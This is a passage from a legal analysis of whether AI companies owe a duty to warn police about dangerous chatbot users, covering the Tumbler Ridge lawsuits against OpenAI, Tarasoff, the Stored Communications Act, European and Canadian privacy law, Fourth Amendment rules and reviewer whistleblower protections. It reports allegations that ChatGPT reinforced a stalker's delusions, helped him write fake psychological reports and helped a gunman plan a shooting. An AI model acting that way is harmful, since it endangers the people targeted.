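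The plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI could foresee the violence. This is their strongest point if their allegations are true. They say two employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Moore had likewise predicted that Poddar would kill, so the court didn't have to ask whether he should have foreseen it. OpenAI says it concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold, and it can point out that the attack came eight months later.

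If the managers and the reviewers did disagree, a jury would have to decide whether the managers' view was reasonable. *Tarasoff* gives professionals room to make mistakes, but it doesn't clearly protect a manager who overrules the people with the relevant expertise, especially if the manager had another reason to avoid a report. The plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's public affairs team made the decision, which the company denies, therefore matters legally as well as morally.

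It is less clear whether there was an identifiable victim. Press accounts of Van Rootselaar's messages don't mention a named target. Poddar didn't name Tarasoff either, but his description fitted only her. A threat like "I want to walk into a building and start firing" doesn't identify a victim in the way that "I'm going to shoot Mr Avery in room 12" does. The plaintiffs can reply that they wanted OpenAI to tell the police, not to warn every potential victim, and that the police don't need a victim's name to visit the person who made the threat.

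Finally, the plaintiffs must prove that a referral would probably have prevented the shooting. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and had once seized guns from her home. A report that she was describing shootings to a chatbot might have persuaded them to reconsider whether guns should be in the house. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons on safety grounds, even if nobody has committed a crime. But they might have interviewed her, found her calm and left. The police in Berkeley did that with Poddar, and he killed Tarasoff about two months later. A jury would need to know what the RCMP would have done in the summer of 2025 and whether that would have prevented the shooting the following February.

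The province also has a problem with the fourth step of negligence, harm. It wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services. Sharma suggests this is why the province keeps calling its costs "extraordinary" and "non-recurring".

Even if the plaintiffs establish a special relationship, a judge could reject the duty under the Rowland factors. The judge would then consider whether AI companies in general should have to warn about users who seem dangerous, and could decide that this would send the police to thousands of harmless people, much as a duty to screen tenants for gang members would have led landlords to reject harmless applicants. The best answer is that the plaintiffs don't need such a broad duty, since a court could limit it to cases in which a trained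 reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the danger is real.

### Did OpenAI promise to protect anyone?

The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty by telling the public that it detects threats and refers them to the police. Lawyers call this kind of claim negligent undertaking. A passer-by has no duty to save a drowning swimmer, but one who starts a rescue has to carry it out with reasonable care. The claim doesn't require a special relationship with Van Rootselaar, so it could survive even if the court rejects the comparison with therapists.

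Under the rule California's courts use, an outsider who was hurt generally has to show not only that OpenAI started something and did it badly, but also one of three things: that its carelessness increased the danger, that it had taken over somebody else's duty to the victim, or that someone relied on its help. Sharma identifies reliance as the untested part of this claim. To prove it, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the police, the school or Van Rootselaar's family took fewer precautions because they trusted OpenAI to raise the alarm. A school in a small Canadian town seems unlikely to have done that.

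Another problem is that OpenAI's statement that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police dates from August 2025, two months after the ban, so nobody could have relied on it in June. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI still had her messages in August and could have reviewed the decision, or that it had made similar promises earlier. But "may refer" commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI's wording since April 2026, "we notify law enforcement", would give the victims of a future attack a better argument.

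Watching someone closely isn't an undertaking by itself, as Kruger's opinion illustrates with a 1982 case. Police were watching a laundromat where someone had stabbed a woman the night before. They noticed a man who looked like the attacker and knew that another woman was inside, but they didn't warn her, and he stabbed her. The court held that they owed her no duty because they hadn't increased the risk or led her to depend on them. OpenAI could argue that its reviewers were in the same position. The decision is harsh, and a jury might well disagree with it, but the judge decides whether there was a duty before any jury hears the case.

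This claim could also discourage companies from making commitments. It depends on what a company has undertaken to do, so company lawyers may prefer vague statements about safety to a published threshold. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring every company to publish its criteria. Canada's Bill C-34 would in effect require this of companies that have criteria.

### OpenAI's other defences

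OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. In motions filed in September, it said that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records were in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI might also use these points to contest causation, since each of those institutions had its own chance to prevent the attack.

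The individual plaintiffs replied in November that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California. They also pointed out that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. If the cases move to Canada, *Tarasoff* will no longer be binding, and a Canadian judge will apply different rules on when one person owes another a duty.

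OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI chatbots in the same way as books and video games. This defence is relevant to the claims about what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar. American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable when someone reads a violent book and then commits a crime, although a chatbot, unlike a book, can answer questions from someone planning a shooting. The defence is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what employees did with information they already had. The plaintiffs could win on it even if every word ChatGPT wrote was protected speech.

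Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act does not seem central to OpenAI's defence so far. This 1996 federal law generally stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote. For example, it protects Facebook when a user posts a libel. OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's replies, so it is doubtful that they count as another person's words.

Section 230 may not protect a company from liability for staying silent. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a woman to sue the owner of Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. She said the owner knew that two men were using the site to find women to rape, but didn't warn its members. The court held that Section 230 didn't block her claim, because she wasn't asking the site to remove or edit anything. It didn't decide whether the owner owed her a warning, so the precedent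 helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs get past Section 230 but doesn't help them establish a special relationship.

OpenAI also disputes the claim that ChatGPT made Van Rootselaar more dangerous. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI presumably offers these figures to show that its safeguards worked, but the refusals also gave the company many reasons to look at her again. How much that matters depends on when the refusals happened and what she was asking for.

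### What the company knew in two other cases

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If nobody at the company had read his conversations, the plaintiff can't rely on a reviewer's judgement as the Tumbler Ridge families do. She would have to show that OpenAI should have noticed the danger or that ChatGPT contributed to it.

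A woman whose husband died in the shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told the court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her accusation is about the help ChatGPT allegedly gave, so it doesn't depend on whether any reviewer knew about the gunman.

In a third case, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the victim says in her complaint that she warned OpenAI herself. Her former boyfriend, an entrepreneur, believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and helped him write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, some of which he sent to her family and colleagues.

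OpenAI's software flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" on 28 August 2025, and the company banned him. It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. Doe blames a human reviewer for restoring it. Her lawyers say the account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot showing this title dates from about 25 September, almost four weeks after the review, so the reviewer may not have had the chance to see it. Doe doesn't have the man's chat logs, and much of what she knows comes from emails to OpenAI on which he copied her.

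On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, naming the man she said was stalking her and asking the company to ban him. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she never heard from the company again. The man went on to threaten her, and on 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and he faced four felony charges, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time.

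Doe doesn't have the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' problem of identifying a victim, because she told OpenAI who she was. She may also have a better claim for negligent undertaking, since OpenAI replied to her personally and she could have relied on its promise to review her report. But a warning would mostly have told her what she already knew. She needed OpenAI to stop her stalker from using ChatGPT and perhaps to tell the police what was in his conversations. Her case is therefore a better test of whether a company must act on a victim's report than of whether it must warn a stranger.

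"Failure to warn" also has an older meaning in product liability, where a manufacturer can be liable for not telling customers about a danger in its product, such as a ladder that slips on wet tiles. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, lists negligence and product liability versions of the failure-to-warn claim in Doe's suit. A court could decide that OpenAI should have warned users that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, without deciding that it must warn people about dangerous users.

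### Where the cases stand

In November, OpenAI asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December, a few days after the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had refused to keep all the shooter's conversations sealed. She has not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty. When she does, she will have to assume, as the court did in *Tarasoff*, that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. If she lets the claim go ahead, that will mean only that OpenAI could be liable if the plaintiffs prove those allegations.

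Doe has won only temporary protection. OpenAI's lawyers offered to take limited steps while they reviewed her request, according to *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). On 13 April a state judge ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This emergency order doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have warned anyone or acted earlier.

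In another federal case over a death linked to ChatGPT, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit while similar cases continued in state court. He noted that liability for failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. A reviewer's note that a user seems suicidal would therefore not necessarily prove in court that the company knew the user might kill someone else.

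### Does liability reward companies for not looking?

Suppose two companies each have a user who asks a chatbot about guns for several weeks and then attacks a shopping centre. At the first company, a reviewer read the conversations and wrote "credible threat, recommend calling the police", but a manager disagreed. The second company doesn't review conversations. The victims' lawyers will find the reviewer's note at the first company and no such note at the second, although the first did more to protect people. If courts make companies liable for what their reviewers know, the cheapest way to limit liability might be to have fewer reviewers.

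Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist is responsible for dangers that a competent professional would have recognised, so ignorance isn't always an excuse. But this standard assumes a relationship and a profession with established practices. AI companies have no agreed standard yet for reading users' conversations. One may develop if most large companies employ trained reviewers, and a victim could then argue that the second company was careless because it didn't employ any. Until then, the second company is probably safer from this type of claim.

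Not reviewing conversations carries other legal risks, however. Plaintiffs can sue over a badly designed chatbot even if nobody at the company read the conversation, and poor safeguards strengthen their claim. A company without reviewers would also miss fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and its reputation would suffer badly after an attack. Most large AI companies already scan for child sexual abuse material, even though American law doesn't require them to look and makes them report what they find. This suggests that a duty to report doesn't always discourage companies from looking. But reviewing threats takes more human labour than scanning for this material, so companies may be more tempted to cut back on it.

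The best solution would be to make careful review a defence. Section 43.92 gives therapists a similar defence if they warn the victim and the police. Legislators could protect an AI company that employs trained reviewers, makes a reasonable decision about each threat they find and records its reasons, whether or not it calls the police. Having reviewers would then reduce the company's legal risk.

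Without such a defence, companies may keep their reviewers but discourage them from writing down what they think. A manager worried about lawsuits could tell staff to discuss difficult cases by phone, or to tick a box instead of explaining why a user seems dangerous. That would make it harder for the next reviewer to recognise a pattern, and it might not protect the company. Moore's superior ordered staff to destroy his notes, and Tarasoff's parents could still sue.

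## When may a conversation be handed to the police?

A company that wants to report a user needs a legal basis for sharing what the user wrote. In the United States, the main restriction is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to protect email and other data that people store with companies. In Europe, Britain and Canada, general privacy laws set the limits. American constitutional law also affects what the police can do with a conversation once they have it.

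### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Under the central rule, 18 U.S.C. 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw), a company that offers a communication or remote computing service to the public must not knowingly reveal the contents of its users' communications to anyone. It also must not knowingly give records about a user, such as a name or email address, to the government. If a company knowingly breaks these rules, a user can sue it for at least $1,000.

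"Contents" covers any information about what a message means, so a company that tells an officer "he says he'll shoot his landlord" has disclosed contents even if it doesn't hand over the chat. Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a threat but withheld the user's messages, and it would still have needed an exception to share its summary.

Congress wrote several exceptions, and five of them matter here.

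| Exception | Who may receive the contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | A governmental entity | A user says he is on his way to kill his landlord |
| Report of child sexual abuse material | NCMEC | The company attaches the chat in which a user uploaded an illegal image |
| Consent | Anyone the consent covers | A woman asks the company to give the police her conversations about the man who is stalking her |
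| Protection of the company's rights or property | Anyone, as far as necessary | A user breaks into the company's servers, and its investigators send the FBI his messages about it |
| Evidence of a crime obtained inadvertently | A law enforcement agency | A technician repairing a database comes across a confession to arson |

These exceptions allow a company to share a conversation but don't require it to. If the company refuses, the police need a warrant or another legal order to compel it.

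A company may argue that every user consented to disclosure by accepting its privacy policy. Courts tend to ask whether a reasonable user would have understood what they were agreeing to, so a plain warning that staff may report threats to the police supports the company's argument better than a vague reference to "legal purposes". Consent is a much safer basis for disclosure when the user is a victim who has asked for help.

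### Emergencies

An emergency disclosure is lawful if it meets five conditions:

- The recipient is a governmental entity, such as a police department. A newspaper or the intended victim doesn't qualify.
- The company believes in good faith that there is an emergency. The belief has to be honest, but it can turn out to be wrong.
- The emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person, including the user. Tax fraud and a threat to scratch someone's car don't count.
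- The emergency requires disclosure without delay.
- The company shares only communications that relate to the emergency.

Suppose a user writes, "I've filled the petrol cans and I'm going to his flat after midnight, when he's asleep." This message easily meets the second, third and fourth conditions. The company can call the local police and send them the message, along with any earlier ones that show who the intended victim is or where he lives. A parallel exception for records lets it add the user's name and internet address. It should leave out unrelated messages, such as the user's questions last year about a rash.

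It is harder to decide when an attack has no stated date, as with the user in an earlier section who asks about shotguns for a week and then writes, "They'll stop laughing soon." When Congress added the emergency exception in 2001, it required an "immediate danger". A year later it removed the word "immediate" and replaced the requirement of a reasonable belief with one of a good-faith belief. The disclosure therefore has to be urgent even though the attack doesn't have to be close, and it can be urgent if the user might act on any day, including today. OpenAI has chosen a stricter rule than the Act's by requiring that the danger be imminent.

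A company that relies on this exception should move quickly. If it discusses the shotgun user for three weeks and learns nothing new, it will struggle to explain why the disclosure couldn't wait for a warrant.

A confession to a ten-year-old crime usually isn't an emergency. If a user writes, "In 2016 I held my business partner under the water and told everyone he'd slipped," nobody is in danger today unless something else suggests that the user may kill again. To give the conversation to the police, the company would have to rely on the exception for evidence it obtained inadvertently, which courts have rarely interpreted.

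That exception seems to suit a rater, who would find the confession by chance, better than a safety reviewer who opened the chat because software had flagged it for violence. But a court could decide that even the rater's discovery wasn't inadvertent, because the company deliberately gave the rater the conversation to read, even though the crime was unexpected.

The exception covers the contents of a message, but Congress oddly included no matching exception for records. A company could apparently give detectives a confession but not the name of the person who typed it. The detectives would need a subpoena to get the name. Since nobody is at risk in the meantime, the company's lawyers can take time to decide.

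The confession "I abused my nephew last summer" falls between these cases, because the crime is in the past but the user may still see the boy. The Act doesn't define "serious physical injury", and a company could honestly believe that a child at risk of rape is in danger of such an injury. The company should look for signs that the user still has access to the nephew before it treats the abuse as only a past crime.

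The emergency exception doesn't seem to cover foreign police, because the Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local agency. The safest way to get information to them is therefore through the FBI, which passed OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer to the authorities in Brazil. OpenAI has promised the Canadian police a direct line, but unless the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, it would need another legal basis, such as the user's consent, to send them the contents of a chat.

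### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Most specialists who have written about this think the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations. As an earlier section explained, Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado argue that a prompt is a communication even if no second person receives it. Their 2026 paper, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, also calls the Act's forty-year-old rules outdated and proposes a single warrant requirement for the contents of people's data. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for over twenty years, and that they have also treated search queries as contents. A chatbot prompt looks much like a search query, and she thinks the model's reply counts as contents too.

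The federal government seems to agree, since a Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Act when he applied for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just reused his template for email warrants. The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's prompts to Grok, but that warrant is sealed, so the public can't see which law it cites.

The best argument on the other side is that the Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to look at it to provide other services. In 2024, a California appeals court applied this to Snap and Meta. Adrian Pina, awaiting trial for his brother's murder, wanted his brother's social media messages for his defence. The court held that the companies fell outside the Act because they could use customers' data for their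 own business purposes.

An AI company that trains its models on users' conversations looks very similar. Its use of raters supports this argument, since they read chats to improve the product, not to store anything for the user. The company might do better to claim that it provides an electronic communication service. But the Act would then protect only messages in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage during transmission or a backup, and a saved chat history may not count as either.

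Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, criticized the Snap decision, and EFF, a digital rights group, asked the California Supreme Court to overrule it. They make the good practical objection that almost every large online service uses customers' data for its own purposes, so the court's reading would leave very little of the Act in force.

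### Judge Corley's order

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on OpenAI's request to keep Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations secret in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. McIntyre reports that there were thousands of messages. OpenAI based its request on the Stored Communications Act, the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law.

Corley rejected all three arguments, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The police had not asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. She called OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law "vague" and noted that, in more than a month, nobody there had claimed a privacy interest. She also thought a blanket seal made little sense because the press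 had already published many of the messages.

She allowed redactions for instructions on making weapons and, according to Bot Mutiny, also protected the names of living people mentioned in the papers. The order unsealed court papers that quote the conversations from 8 December. The complete logs stayed sealed while the two sides worked out what to remove.

Corley found that OpenAI, which had to justify the secrecy, had not persuaded her. She did not decide that chatbots fall outside the Act. Her order doesn't bind other courts, and another judge could reach a different answer after a fuller argument. Some accounts overstate the ruling. For example, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) suggests that a company can disclose chats at its "sole discretion", which would be true only if no privacy law applied.

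Bot Mutiny reports that Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that it is unable to consent to disclosure itself. Under the Act, the intended recipient of a message can agree to its release. If OpenAI is the recipient of everything people type into ChatGPT, it could share any prompt with anyone, and the Act would barely restrict chatbot companies even if it covered them. Pell and Salgado's view that a prompt needs no second party supports the opposite conclusion, because only the author can consent to the release of a message that has no recipient.

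OpenAI has reason to want the Act to apply, because it would help the company resist civil subpoenas for users' chats, a subject that Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) covers. The Act would also restrict OpenAI little when a life is at risk, because the emergency exception covers those cases. A company that is unsure whether the Act applies should act as if it does, even though this will sometimes stop it from volunteering an old confession.

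### Privacy law in Europe and Canada

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't ban disclosure and then list exceptions. Instead, a company needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data, and three of these could support a report to the police:

- **A legal obligation.** If the Digital Services Act requires a company to report a suspected threat to life, the company can rely on that duty. An obligation under American law doesn't count.
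- **Vital interests.** A company can share data to save someone's life, but this is meant for cases where no other basis clearly fits.
- **Legitimate interests.** A company can share data for a good reason of its own if the user's interests don't outweigh it. The preamble to the GDPR names reporting possible crimes to the authorities as a legitimate interest.

The last of these could cover the drowned business partner as well as tonight's attack, so an old confession may be easier to report in Europe than in the United States. But the GDPR puts extra limits on data about criminal offences and leaves much of the detail to each country.

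A company also has to limit what it shares to what is necessary. Suppose the user in Lyon who plans to "make them all pay" in September has also spent two years asking about depression and his parents' divorce. The police need the threats, the questions about guns, and enough information to find him, but not the messages about the divorce. If he mentioned a recent suicide attempt, they may need to know about it, because it affects how officers should approach him.

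If the data is in the EU, sending a report to the FBI requires a further justification under the GDPR, but sending one to the French police doesn't. The GDPR allows a transfer out of the EU for important reasons of public interest. It also allows one to save a life, but only if the person whose data it is can't give consent, so this exception seldom applies to someone planning an attack. An American court order isn't enough by itself, and generally needs the support of a treaty or one of the GDPR's other grounds for a transfer.

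British law is similar, but under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that shares data to prevent or detect crime, respond to an emergency or protect a vulnerable person no longer has to weigh its reasons against the user's interests. It still has to show that sharing the data is necessary.

In Canada, an exception in the federal privacy law lets a company hand a conversation to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. This covers the ten-year-old confession. A second exception covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security, but the company must then promptly tell the user in writing about the disclosure. A company that fears violence would usually prefer the first exception, because the notice could provoke the user. Canadian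 privacy law therefore probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from reporting Van Rootselaar in June 2025, if its staff had reasonable grounds to think she was about to commit a crime.

The constitution may limit Canadian police who ask for more. Lee, a lawyer in British Columbia, thinks there is a strong argument that it protects chatbot conversations from unreasonable searches, but says she knows of no appeal court that has decided the question.

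### What American police may open without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it doesn't restrict a private company that reads its own users' chats. But the police generally need a warrant to search something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Lawyers increasingly think that this includes conversations with a chatbot. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a panel that thought people don't give up their privacy by typing to a company's chatbot, because chatbots have become an essential part of modern life. Best Lawyers compares a prompt to an email, for which a federal appeals court required a warrant in 2010. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 Judge Stein stressed that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI, but he was deciding what OpenAI had to give its opponents in a civil lawsuit,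 not what the police could read.

If the Fourth Amendment does protect a chat, whether police need a warrant to read it depends largely on what the company's staff have already looked at. Under the private-search rule, officers can examine without a warrant what a private person has already examined and handed over, because they learn nothing new. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a damaged parcel. Employees of a courier company had opened it, found bags of white powder and called the authorities. The Court held that agents could look at the bags again without a warrant.

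Four years earlier, the court had ruled that FBI agents should have gotten a warrant before watching films that a carrier had delivered to the wrong company. The company's employees had opened the boxes and read the labels, but they had not watched the films.

**United States v. Ackerman (2016)** applied the rule to online reports of child sexual abuse. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four images. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC counts as part of the government for this purpose, and that its analyst had searched more than AOL had, since the text and the other three attachments could have contained anything. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

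In **United States v. Wilson (2021)**, Google's system recognised four images in Luke Wilson's email account and reported them without any employee opening them. A police officer opened them without a warrant, then described what he saw to get one. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that he had carried out an unlawful search, because he learned exactly what the images showed, while Google's report had given only a general category. It made no difference that someone at Google had once looked at other copies of the same pictures. The court threw out the conviction.

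Courts disagree about this. A California state court had already upheld Wilson's separate state conviction, which arose from the same search. The federal appeals courts that cover Texas and Ohio also allowed officers to open matched files, in 2018 and 2020 respectively. They reasoned that a hash match makes a file's contents almost certain, so opening it reveals little. In 2024 the appeals court that covers New York agreed with *Wilson*, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

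The more permissive rulings are less useful for chatbot conversations than they seem. A hash match identifies a known picture, but when a classifier labels a new image or a paragraph of text "violent threat", the label is only an estimate. Even in Texas or Ohio, prosecutors would find it hard to argue that an officer who reads the paragraph learns nothing new.

### Keeping the evidence usable

A reviewer should record exactly what they read or opened, because an officer may be allowed to look at only the same material. A useful note would be: "At 14:10 I read messages 212 to 240 and opened the first of three photographs. I did not open the other two." The note should also state which results came only from software. If the company exports a whole account of 3,000 messages and writes in its report that "we reviewed the user's activity", nobody will be able to answer when a defence lawyer asks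 which messages a person had read.

Officers can usually cite a software match when they apply for a warrant, so reviewers don't need to open every file to spare the police that step. If the file stays closed, nobody else has to see a picture of a child being abused.

The other danger is that an officer may informally ask a reviewer to search a user's conversations, for example to check whether he has mentioned his ex-wife. If the reviewer runs that search as a favour, a court may treat the reviewer as the officer's agent, and the search as one that needed a warrant. The judge could then exclude whatever the reviewer found, and perhaps other evidence that the police found because of it. If Congress forced companies to scan for illegal images, evidence from those scans could be excluded for the same reason.

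Courts look at whether the government encouraged the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the court that had decided *Wilson* held that Yahoo and Facebook were not government agents when they investigated and reported a user, because they were acting to keep child exploitation off their services. A company can therefore finish an investigation it began for its own safety reasons, even if it is in touch with the police. The reviewer should note when the investigation started and which searches came before any call from the police.

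A reviewer who gets such a call should pass it to the company's legal team without searching for anything. American police can require a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request once. Lee describes a similar arrangement in Canada, where an officer can demand that a company keep the data and then ask a judge to order the company to hand it over. If the officer says the ex-wife is in danger now, the legal team can treat the call as an emergency request and decide within minutes whether to share the relevant messages.

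## What risks does the individual reviewer run?

A reviewer may think a user is dangerous, escalate the conversation, and then learn that the company won't tell the police. According to the Wall Street Journal, this happened to some OpenAI staff in June 2025. Any of them could have phoned the Canadian police without the company's permission.

Suppose a safety reviewer at an AI company in San Francisco reads, "I burned down Keller's warehouse in May, and his house is next." She escalates the message, but her manager decides the user is making it up. That evening she calls the police. If she tells them only what she read and takes no files with her, she is unlikely to be prosecuted or successfully sued. She is much more likely to lose her job, and her protection against that depends on where she works and whether she is an employee.

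### Can a confidentiality agreement stop her?

American courts generally won't enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports a crime to the police, because doing so would let companies buy silence about crimes. California has a version of this rule in § 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which prohibits employers from adopting or enforcing a policy that prevents employees from giving information to a law enforcement agency when the employees have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of the law.

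The agreement can still stop her from telling a journalist or posting the conversation online. It may even stop her from warning Keller, because the Californian rule covers disclosures to the authorities and to certain people at her company, but not to a potential victim.

Agreements can also deter people from making reports that the law allows. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. An AI company could avoid deterring its reviewers by stating in their contracts that they may report a suspected crime to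 the police.

Section 1102.5 has an exception for employers' rules that protect trade secrets. A confession to arson is very unlikely to be a trade secret, but the company's instructions to reviewers and the way its software flags threats might be. The reviewer doesn't need to disclose either to report the confession to the police.

If the company accuses her of revealing a trade secret, section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law. The immunity applies only if she made the disclosure in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation doesn't have to be the employer's, so she can report a user's suspected arson. Congress added the immunity in 2016 so that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" with trade-secret lawsuits,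 according to the law firm Troutman. It also covers contractors, whom many whistleblower laws leave out.

The protection doesn't safeguard the reviewer's job, or excuse her if she broke into a part of the company's system she had no right to enter. It lists federal, state and local officials, so it doesn't clearly cover a reviewer who calls the police in Nairobi. If she also sends the conversation to a newspaper, it doesn't cover that disclosure.

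A lawyer is a useful first call if nobody is in immediate danger. In 2018, a court granted immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act for the first time, to a dismissed manager who had disclosed company secrets to her attorney, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

### Could the user sue her?

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure applies to companies, not to their employees, so a user would have difficulty suing a reviewer under it for reporting evidence of a crime.

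She would take a bigger risk by searching for more evidence. Federal law punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this law doesn't apply to someone who misuses information they were entitled to open. If the company's software showed her the warehouse message, she can repeat it to the police without breaking that law. But she may be committing a crime if she borrows a colleague's password to find the user's address.

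European privacy law is riskier for the reviewer, because someone who takes personal data from work for their own purposes can become responsible for how they use it. In Britain it is an offence to knowingly disclose personal data without the consent of the company that controls it, but there is a defence if the disclosure was necessary to prevent or detect a crime. A British reviewer could rely on that defence if she gave the police one threatening message, but probably not if she took home a month of conversations.

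The user might also sue her for defamation, saying that she falsely accused him of arson. In California, what people tell the police is protected unless they know it is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true. He therefore could not win if she made an honest mistake, even a somewhat careless one. Making a false police report is likewise a crime only if she knows the report is false.

These protections are weaker for anything a reviewer tells other people. Suppose a reviewer who can't see usernames works out from a user's job and home town that he must be a certain electrician, and names him on social media. If the user was a different electrician, the reviewer has publicly accused an innocent man. Even in a call to the police, a reviewer should say "a user wrote that he burned down a warehouse" and keep any guess about the user's identity separate.

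### An employee in California

Section 1102.5 also forbids employers to punish employees for telling the police about a suspected violation of the law. The California Court of Appeal's *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc* (2015) shows that this can cover a report about a coworker. Cardenas, a dental hygienist, told the police that a colleague might have stolen her wedding ring at work, and officers came to the dental practice and questioned the staff. The dentist told her that the situation was causing tension and fired her. The ring turned up at the office the next day. A jury found that she was fired because of the report.

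Cardenas still won $117,768. She needed only a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law, and nobody established whether the ring had been stolen or mislaid. The dentist's company argued that the statute covers only wrongdoing connected with the employer's business. Two of the three judges rejected this because the statute contains no such limit. The dissenting judge thought legislators had wanted to protect whistleblowers, not people with private complaints. A threat to burn down someone's house concerns the public much more than a missing ring, so the reviewer would have a reasonable case even on that view.

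The statute's coverage of reports about users is less certain. An appeals court ruled in 2013 that it protects reports about third parties "such as contractors and employees", as *Court Extends California Whistleblower Protection To Third Party Violations* (2013) explains. A trial court later read that ruling as covering third parties "with some relationship to that employer", according to Trellis' *Defendants' Demurrer to Amended Petition/Complaint* (2022). A user with an account has a relationship of a kind with the employer, as a customer, but the courts in these cases weren't considering strangers whose messages a reviewer reads.

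Another problem is that the statute refers to a "violation", so it protects the reviewer more clearly when she reports last year's fire than when she tries to prevent the next one. A sensible legislator would want the reverse. The confession about the warehouse describes a crime that has already happened. If the user had written only "Keller's house is next", the message might not have described a crime. In California a threat is generally a crime only if it puts the threatened person in fear, and Keller doesn't know about a message typed to a chatbot. The reviewer could still argue that she reasonably believed it was a crime.

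California's protection applies even if reporting wrongdoing is part of the employee's job, according to the law firm Seyfarth, so she doesn't lose it because she is paid to look for threats. Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut this. The company would probably reply that it fired her for mishandling users' data, which is much easier to argue if she photographed her screen.

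California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives the reviewer almost no extra protection in this case, although it seems at first to be written for someone like her.

| | Section 1102.5 | What SB 53 adds |
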